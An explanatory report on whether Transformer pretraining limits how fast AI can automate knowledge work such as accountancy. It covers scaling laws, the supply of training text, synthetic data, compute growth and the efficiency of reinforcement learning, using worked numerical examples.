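# Does generative pretraining with Transformers limit how fast AI can take over knowledge work?

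## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing. Systems built around these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write software, answer graduate-level science questions and draft business documents. Nearly all of these models use the Transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Generative pretraining is the first and broadest stage of their training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text.

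Much knowledge work takes text as input and produces text as output, so it is an obvious target for these systems. Researchers disagree about whether the systems can take over all of it, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use words differently. Some expect developers to get there by improving the systems they already have. Others expect this approach to stall, in which case full replacement would have to wait until someone finds and builds a different technique.

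### What a Transformer does with a sentence

To process a sentence such as "The client paid the invoice.", software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example treats each word as one token and ignores the full stop. The model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the vectors for this sentence and adds information about each token's position, because the next operation, attention, does not account for word order by itself.

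Suppose the input so far is "The client paid the" and the model has to supply the next token. From each token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector of the final "the", it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including that one. Each comparison yields a single number, larger when the two vectors line up. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weightings that add up to one. Perhaps "paid" gets 0.6 and "client" 0.25, and the two occurrences of "the" share the rest. The output for this position is the sum of the value vectors in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation for all positions at once:

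$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the comparisons from growing too large for training to work well.

After attention, a small network processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats both steps with different numbers. The original Transformer, a translation system, had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. The GPT models kept only the writing half. By the last layer, the vector at the final "the" can carry information about a client, a payment and a missing object. The model converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The token "invoice" might get 25%, "bill" 20% and "elephant" almost nothing.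 The software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the calculation again to get the next.

The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that produce the queries, keys, values and final probabilities. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and answering questions does not change them. They stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Any information the model needs about a particular client must therefore already be in the weights or appear in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. The first GPT had a window of 512 tokens. By 2024, Google reported a window of up to a million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*.

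Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce one number, the average prediction loss. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described the first GPT, a 12-layer Transformer that they trained on over 7,000 unpublished books. Their objective was to make the probability of the actual text as high as possible, which is the same as making this average as low as possible:

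$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token that actually came next, $k$ is the size of the context window and $\Theta$ is the weights. In an invented example, the model gives "client" a probability of 1% after "The", then gives "paid" 5%, the second "the" 50% and "invoice" 25%. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 3.00, 0.69 and 1.39, so the average loss is 2.42. Training nudges every weight in the direction that lowers this average, repeating this over the whole collection. The first GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 on its books, which corresponds to an average loss of about 2.91, as if the model were choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens each time.

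The formula has no term for whether the text is true or useful. A web page with one question about depreciation might well have five more after it, and a model that continued the question that way would be predicting well.

### What developers have added since 2018

The first GPT needed separate training on labelled examples for each task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and its early landmark was instruction tuning. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers to users' requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a second model learned to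 predict the rankings. Its predictions were the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, although the architecture was the same. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. These comparisons measure which answers people liked on requests from OpenAI's customers, which is quite different from measuring professional competence. Still, post-training alone produced the gain, so it is risky to infer what a model can be made to do from how it behaves after pretraining.

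Developers later added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems and an automatic check decides whether the result earns a reward. They also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This uses more inference compute, the computing power used when a trained model works on a task. Developers also build a scaffold around the model. This is software that gives the model tools, memory files and a working loop, so that it can open a spreadsheet, run a calculation, look at the result and carry on. An agent is a model in such a loop that pursues a goal with little supervision.

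### Two senses of "the current route"

The current route, in the narrow sense, is only a large Transformer pretrained to predict text. The broad sense adds reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and memory files.

Taken narrowly, the title question is close to settled, because no leading developer relies on pretraining alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. Someone who claims that text prediction will never do an accountant's job and someone who points out that the models keep getting better at accountancy may both be right, because the first is talking about pretraining alone and the second about models that combine it with these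 other methods.

The broad question is open. Pretraining still matters to it because the additions to pretraining build on what it supplies. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that most of what current models know still comes from human-curated data, mainly text, and that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards refines how they reason over it. A weakness in pretraining might therefore survive every addition, or an addition might repair it, so each case has to be argued separately.

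The broad sense also needs a limit, because without one no failure could count against it. It excludes systems that learn entirely from their own trial and error, with no human text to start from, and systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of tokens. It includes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, because they are still Transformers that learn to predict text. Continual learning, in which a model learns from experience after deployment and retains both what it learns and what it knew before, is harder to classify. A Transformer whose weights were updated every night based on the day's work would have the same architecture but would no longer be run the way models are now.

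### A task, a job and a replacement

Knowledge work is work that produces information or decisions and that a person can do mostly at a computer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, counts an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Up to 40% of such an occupation's weighted tasks can therefore be non-digital.

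This report uses accountancy as a running example. O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 29 tasks in its older profile of accountants. One is to prepare adjusting journal entries, the corrections that put income and expenses into the right period. An AI system has done a task if it receives the ledger, the invoices and a clear request, and returns correct entries. GDPval's tasks are similar. Each has a request, often with reference files, and requires a deliverable that experts compare with a professional's.

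An accountant's job consists of all 29 tasks, plus knowing which one to do next. Some are much like the journal entries (computing taxes owed, reconciling accounts), but the list also includes interviewing workers, inspecting cash on hand, supervising audits and advising clients on long-range tax plans. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, and they put the full context into each prompt. They acknowledge that finding out what the task is often takes effort in real life, and the models they tested did worse with less context. Even if a model won every GDPval comparison, the results wouldn't show whether it could do an accountant's job.

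Full replacement is stricter still. It means that AI does all of the job's tasks, including those that arise unannounced, at acceptable quality and cost, with no human worker. For example, a system reconciling a supplier's account might find that the supplier shares an address with the finance director, which nobody had asked it to look into. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-4 period, calls such cases the "long tail", meaning tasks that are missing from the training data, hard to put into words or too risky to hand over. Its technical claims have aged, but its distinction between automating most tasks and automating all of them still holds. If an accountant has to stay for the last 5% of the work, the firm may need far fewer accountants, but it has not replaced them in the sense used here.

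Employment projections can differ even between closely related occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, from a base of about 1.58 million according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, but that employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6%. These projections do not measure what AI can do, but they are a reason not to treat "accounting" as a single thing that machines either take over or don't.

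### Ceiling, slowdown and price limit

"The technique has limits" can mean that it will never do knowledge work, that it will improve more and more slowly, or that it can do the work only at a cost nobody would pay.

A ceiling means that the technique can never do some part of the work. Evidence for one would be results that stay flat, below an acceptable standard, while developers multiply the training data, the computing power and the time the model has to reason. The evidence would be stronger if several developers got stuck at the same level, and stronger still if someone could explain from the design why more resources should not help. Flat results alone can come from a faulty test. A claim that a ceiling exists is much easier to refute than to establish, because it takes only one system built with the current approach that reliably does the supposedly impossible task.

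In a slowdown, progress continues, but each step takes more input or time than the last. Suppose every halving of the error rate takes ten times the computing power. Cutting errors from 10% to 1.25% takes three halvings, and so a thousand times the computing power. A slowdown would show up as equal gains that need growing multiples of input or longer stretches of time. For example, the length of task that a model can complete might double in six months, then in a year, then in two.

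A price limit applies when the system can do the work but costs more than a person. The median accountant or auditor in the United States earned $81,680 a year in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $39 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. A four-hour reconciliation then costs around $157 in wages. Let an AI attempt cost $20 (an invented figure) and an accountant's check take an hour. If $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $r$ the cost of the check and $p$ the chance that the result passes, the expected cost of one acceptable reconciliation is

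$$\frac{c + r}{p}$$

provided that attempts are independent and the checker misses nothing. With $p$ at one half this comes to about $119, and the machine is cheaper. With $p$ at one third it is about $178, and the accountant is. Most of the cost in this example is human checking, so cheaper chips would not help much, whereas higher reliability would. And as long as the checker is there, the arrangement is not full replacement at all.

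One way to tell a price limit from a ceiling is to raise the budget. If the system succeeds when it can spend a hundred times as much on reasoning and retries, the obstacle is price, and prices can fall. If it still fails, a ceiling becomes more likely. The difference matters for timing because only a ceiling makes a new technique necessary. A slowdown or a high price can also cause a long delay, which a better technique might shorten but isn't needed to end.

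### The two opposing cases

One view is that the current route, broadly defined, is enough. AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres to expand computing power. The news site Transformer judges it increasingly likely that language models will cross some threshold of general intelligence before a rival approach can pull ahead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, partly agrees. He has said that existing techniques might scale up to artificial general intelligence "with some innovation", but he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Those who hold the view outright think that more computing power, more reinforcement learning and better scaffolds will fix today's failures, and that the remaining delay is a matter of engineering and investment.

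The opposing view is that current methods lack something essential that scale will not supply. Yann LeCun said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and his former teacher Rich Sutton are convinced that intelligence comes from trial and error. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models alone can produce truly new ideas. LeCun, Silver and Cao have all started companies based on such doubts, so they also have a financial stake in the debate.

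LeCun's claim is about human-level AI, Silver's is about superintelligence and Cao's is about invention. Each could be right even if the current approach came to automate most of the work in an accounts department. The optimists' claim doesn't settle the question about jobs either, because a system could cross "some threshold of general intelligence" and still be unable to keep a client's books for a year without supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, assessed that agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully. It considered a plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible between then and 2030.

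## How far more computing power and more text can carry pretraining

Developers lower a model's average prediction loss mainly by giving it more parameters or training it on more text, both of which take more computing power. Researchers have measured how much each one helps, and the results fit a formula closely enough that developers can use it to plan expensive training runs. The formula is an obvious place to look for a limit on pretraining, although loss is an imperfect measure of what an employer wants.

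### The scaling law and how it changed

In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell along a power law as they increased the parameters, the text or the computing power, meaning that each doubling of an input multiplied the loss by a constant factor. For parameters, that factor was about 0.95 when text was plentiful. Returns diminished when they increased only the parameters or only the text.

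"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most of any increase in computing power to train a larger model. With ten times the computing power, the model should be 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3, for example, was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

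In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters and concluded, unlike Kaplan and colleagues, that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through came from models whose learning rate was still high. This made moderate amounts of text look less useful than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the 2022 advice and lists other causes of the disagreement that later researchers identified, such as different ways of counting parameters.

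Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It took about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it did better on a large range of tests. They also proposed a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

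$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, either "invoice" or "bill" could follow "The client paid the". The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. More parameters shrink only the second term, and more text shrinks only the third.

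The 2022 paper's main advice was right, but its constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding added to the error. The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter. Its constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the parameter term, and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the text term.

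### What ten times the computing power buys

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this fit gives

$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

Training takes roughly six floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, so a run of this size needs about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. A developer with ten times as much computing power could multiply parameters and text by about 3.16 each, or multiply parameters by ten and use the same text.

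| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Loss from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.974 |
| Both grow | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10× | 1.921 |
| Only parameters grow | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 1.929 |
| Both grow | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.886 |
| Only parameters grow | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100× | 1.909 |
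| Unlimited parameters | no limit | 1.4 trillion | no limit | 1.892 |

A lack of new text hardly matters for the first tenfold increase, because the developer who adds only parameters still gets about 85% of the improvement that the developer with more text gets. After the second tenfold increase the gap is wider, and the developer with more text has reached a loss the other could not match with a model of any size. In this formula, then, a fixed stock of text limits how low the loss can go, but a developer approaches that limit gradually.

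Even with enough text, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.053 and the second by 0.035, because the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks by about a third each time. This slowdown with respect to computing power has been there from the start, but it need not show up as a slowdown over time if computing power keeps multiplying at the same rate.

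These values may not be accurate to the third decimal place. The standard error of $E$ alone is 0.03, more than half the gain from the first tenfold increase, and Chinchilla is over four times larger than the largest models used in the fit. Loss also depends on the tokenizer and the text, so these values don't apply to a different company's model.

### Why a lower loss doesn't tell you which jobs become possible

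Small differences in loss can go with noticeable differences in competence. A fall in loss from 1.974 to 1.921 is equivalent to choosing among about 6.8 equally likely tokens instead of about 7.2. The same fit gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

A small fall in loss can come with a large gain in useful ability or with none, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens matter little to the work an accountant, for example, is paid to do. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token memo, an account code, decides whether a journal entry is right. If a better model raises the probability of the correct code from 1% to 90%, the average loss on the memo falls by 0.0045. Slightly better guesses at words like "the" and "regarding" could produce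 the same fall while the model still gets the code wrong.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that, across two families of older open models, loss on MMLU's mathematics questions fell by 31% while accuracy stayed at 19 to 20%. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín calls the flat result a capability ceiling, but the evidence for one is weak. He used only 250 mathematics questions, and the largest model had 30 billion parameters. Every model also scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that something about the format caused errors. Chinchilla, which has the same basic design, had already averaged 67.5% across all of MMLU in 2022. Marín's result does show that a skill should not be inferred from a loss curve without testing the skill itself.

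A more principled argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input can remove:

$$R^{*} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before the input is seen, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If a ledger and a set of invoices fully determine the correct entries, $R^{*}$ is 1. If an invoice is missing, $R^{*}$ is lower, and no amount of training can recover what was on it. Majumdar separates gaps that more context could close, like the missing invoice, from gaps that come from taste, as in creative writing. He finds that published scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics tests that have levelled off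 did so near a perfect score. That fits the theory, although inconsistent grading could also explain the low writing scores.

The bound applies to every architecture, so it is no reason to abandon Transformers. It also applies to people, but an accountant can overcome it by phoning the supplier, and a model with tools and permission could do the same.

### How much text there is

The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) compared this growth with the supply of public text written by people. They estimated that Google's index contained about 250 billion web pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or around 510 trillion tokens in total. Much of this is junk, and they judged that developers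 could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then raised their estimate because developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them worked, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, in a summary also titled *Will we run out of data?*.

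If the trends continued, a single training run would use the entire stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. That would happen about a year earlier if developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends so that it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI originally forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026, and PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* attributes the later date partly to new techniques for making better use of existing data. The forecast period has now begun, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has reached the limit because developers of leading models such as GPT-4 stopped disclosing the size of their datasets.

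In the median case, the training run that exhausts the stock of text uses around 400 trillion tokens and $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations. For a model with a matching 20 trillion parameters, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.838, only 0.02 above $E$. This extrapolates across nearly five powers of ten in computing power, and the 0.02 gap is smaller than the uncertainty in $E$. Still, the result suggests that text would run short at around the same time as easy reductions in loss run out. A developer who found another 400 trillion tokens of similar web text in 2029 might gain little from them.

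Paying people to write more text is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social platforms each hold perhaps a quadrillion tokens, but using them would gravely violate people's privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

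### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one full pass over the training text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study by Muennighoff and others found that repeating text for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as using fresh text. In that study, worthwhile gains continued to about 16 epochs, and gains ended at 40.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. For every repeated run they also had runs of the same model on fresh text, so they could read off how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102% of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half at a critical number of epochs,

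$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

where $D$ counts repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this gives about 5.5 epochs, and at 300 it gives about 10. When they held the text fixed at half a billion tokens, the lowest loss they predicted was for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, any further computing power raised the loss, since a bigger model or another epoch led to more overfitting, in which the model fits the particular training text so closely that it gets worse on new text.

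That apparent low ceiling may be specific to the training recipe, since Chai and Xiong used only one and other researchers have shown that the recipe matters a great deal. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing power. The standard recipe overfitted in the same way. They then retuned the settings, including raising the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation, to about 30 times its usual value. With these changes, the loss kept falling as they added parameters. By extrapolation, it would level off at 3.43.

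They did better still by training several models (an ensemble) on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. With unlimited models in the ensemble, the loss would level off at 3.27, even though each model had just 300 million parameters. One explanation is that each model learns different regularities in the text, so together they miss less. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the loss from larger ensembles of larger models. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing power, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test, ensembles trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat ordinary further training on 73 billion.

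These experiments used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text, and the claim that the advantage persists at larger scales rests on extrapolation. Even if the full 5.17-fold advantage held, it would postpone the shortage by just under two years, with demand for text growing 2.4-fold a year.

### Having models write the text

In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. The volume of synthetic data is therefore not an obstacle, but its quality may be. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the rarer features of human writing until their own output becomes bland and unrealistic, which researchers call model collapse.

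Rewriting human documents seems to avoid the worst of model collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Rephrased text caused no visible degradation, but mixtures that included textbooks written from scratch by a model showed the pattern that model-collapse theory predicts. These results cover a single round of training, while model collapse is mainly a concern over many rounds.

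If a model can't become better than the one that writes its training text, synthetic data only helps developers catch up. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 22 billion parameters on a mixture with 32% rewritten text, a share they had predicted from much smaller runs. On 10 of 16 kinds of text, it had a lower loss than the model that did the rewriting, with a tenth of the training compute. The rewriter still had a slightly lower loss on average, largely because it did better on code, which made up more of its training data.

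Their second experiment is closer to the position of a leading developer, which has no better model than its own to use. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of natural text, then had it rewrite the documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, a new model of the same size trained on both the originals and the rewrites beat the best model trained on the originals alone. The rewriting model had been trained only on those 5 billion tokens, so the gain must have come from presenting the same content in forms that were easier to learn from.

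Training a model on forty rewrites of a web page about sales tax may teach it sales tax more thoroughly, but it won't teach it why one particular client books its freight costs under marketing. Much of an accountant's useful knowledge is specific to clients in this way, and more pretraining text of any origin would not supply it.

### Computing power to 2030

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. At the fourfold rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each took around $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, according to estimates. From there, computing power would have to keep growing fourfold a year for about five years before a training run used up the text.

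The current growth rate of training computing power may not hold, because part of it came from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on the current trend developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and the other sources of growth continued unchanged, computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.9 a year, and a tenfold increase would take 26 months. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, in one data centre or several.

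Further growth then depends on chip factories, electricity and money. Villalobos and colleagues mention all three and expect them to slow the growth of datasets after about 2030. They write that US grids were already struggling to meet demand from data centres in 2024, and that new transmission lines often take many years to plan and build. At the upper end of their projection, spending on computing power rises to 1% of the world's economic output, or roughly a trillion dollars. Companies might spend that much if they expected AI to replace a large part of the knowledge workforce, but almost certainly wouldn't otherwise. Funding for each increase in computing power therefore depends on what AI achieved with the previous ones.

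A shortage of computing power is already affecting decisions at OpenAI. The company pulled back from its video generator, Sora, which was expensive and used a different technical approach. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that two separate lines of models are hard to sustain when computing power is limited, according to the trade publication R&D World.

These constraints make progress slower and more expensive, but they don't limit what a Transformer can learn. A different technique would escape them only if it needed less computing power.

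### Has pretraining hit a wall?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that the gains from scaling have already begun to fade. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the decades-long trend towards denser computer chips, which eventually ran out. According to R&D World, he cited Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he considered only okay after years of promotion.

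Marcus is right that a power law is an observed regularity and could break down, but his examples are weak evidence that it has. One model from Meta could have disappointed for many reasons. GPT-5 is a poor test of whether more computing power still helps, because OpenAI probably used less to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence for the view that pretraining has reached a limit. OpenAI presented it in February 2025 as its largest model yet, and the reception was modest. But the formula predicts only a modest improvement, since a tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the reducible loss. GPT-4.5 also came out a few months after o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, so users were comparing the benefit of extra pretraining with that of extra reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought more impressive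 gains at the time and was cheaper to increase, so developers had reason to shift their spending to it even if pretraining had not reached a limit.

They have since returned to large pretraining runs. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly finished one codenamed Spud. Brockman said it brought together about two years of research and that better pretraining makes every later step easier, since a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes while learning by trial and error. This is plausible, and if he is right, judging a pretrained model on its own would understate its value. But Brockman is OpenAI's president and was describing a forthcoming product, and he gave no figure for how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

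Public measurements can't provide that figure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* list scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, in September 2026. The best score has risen much faster since April 2024 than before, and by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

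So the performance of finished models has not leveled off. But the index scores models after all their training, and the faster growth began in the same year that models trained to reason at length appeared. The scores would look much the same if pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning had made up the difference. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to give the same later training to two models that differ only in pretraining, then compare the results. Only a few companies could afford to do that at the largest scale.

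## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning after pretraining

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If reinforcement learning can keep adding ability, a limit on pretraining matters much less. If it only makes models more reliable at what pretraining already made possible, or soon becomes too expensive to extend, then the limits of pretraining still apply even with reinforcement learning added.

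### One training step

A model can be trained on a bookkeeping task with a known answer, such as finding the unexplained difference between a bank statement and a ledger. The model attempts the task many times, and the attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 48 mathematics problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in total. Each attempt could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution.

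Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts get the right answer. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores 0.75 above average and each failed one 0.25 below it. Researchers call this difference from the average the advantage, and many methods also divide it by the spread of the rewards. Training changes the weights so that every token in a successful attempt becomes a little more probable and every token in a failed one a little less. The updated model produces the next batch of attempts.

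Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model gets the whole reconciliation right except the last line, training discourages the correct steps along with the mistake. Correct steps appear more often in successful attempts, so training eventually favors them, but this takes many attempts. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

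### The information in a pass or a fail

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its result, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

Tasks are most useful for training when the model already succeeds at them about half the time. At a 1% success rate, an attempt provides on average a twelfth as much information as it does at 50%. Each success at the 1% rate provides 6.6 bits, but there are 99 failures for every success, and a failure provides almost no information because it was expected.

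Even then, 768 attempts yield at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes, from up to 11 million generated tokens. Pretraining provides much more information because it compares the model's prediction with the actual text at every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits per token. Text as long as one full attempt therefore carries about 41,000 times as many bits as a pass-or-fail signal at a 50% success rate, and about 500,000 times as many at 1%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has published similar figures. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong forum commentary, reports his estimate that reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining.

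The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage. Most of those 2.8 bits come from the part of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and a model can learn little from that part. The single bit from reinforcement learning is about whether the answer was right, which is what an employer cares about, so reinforcement learning can improve accuracy a good deal with very little information. Its main difficulty is with long tasks, because an agent that works for eight hours and then fails receives at most the same one bit as a model that answered a question in a minute.

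### How the gains level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) finding out how performance grows with the computing power that goes into reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ the pass rate after computing power $C$, and $A$ the plateau. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power that brings half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best recipe had a $B$ of about 2, which means that three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 90% of the gain and ten times brings 99%, so more of the same training then adds almost nothing. An eight-billion-parameter model levelled off at a pass rate of about 0.61 on problems held back from training.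 The curve was regular enough that the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted its end.

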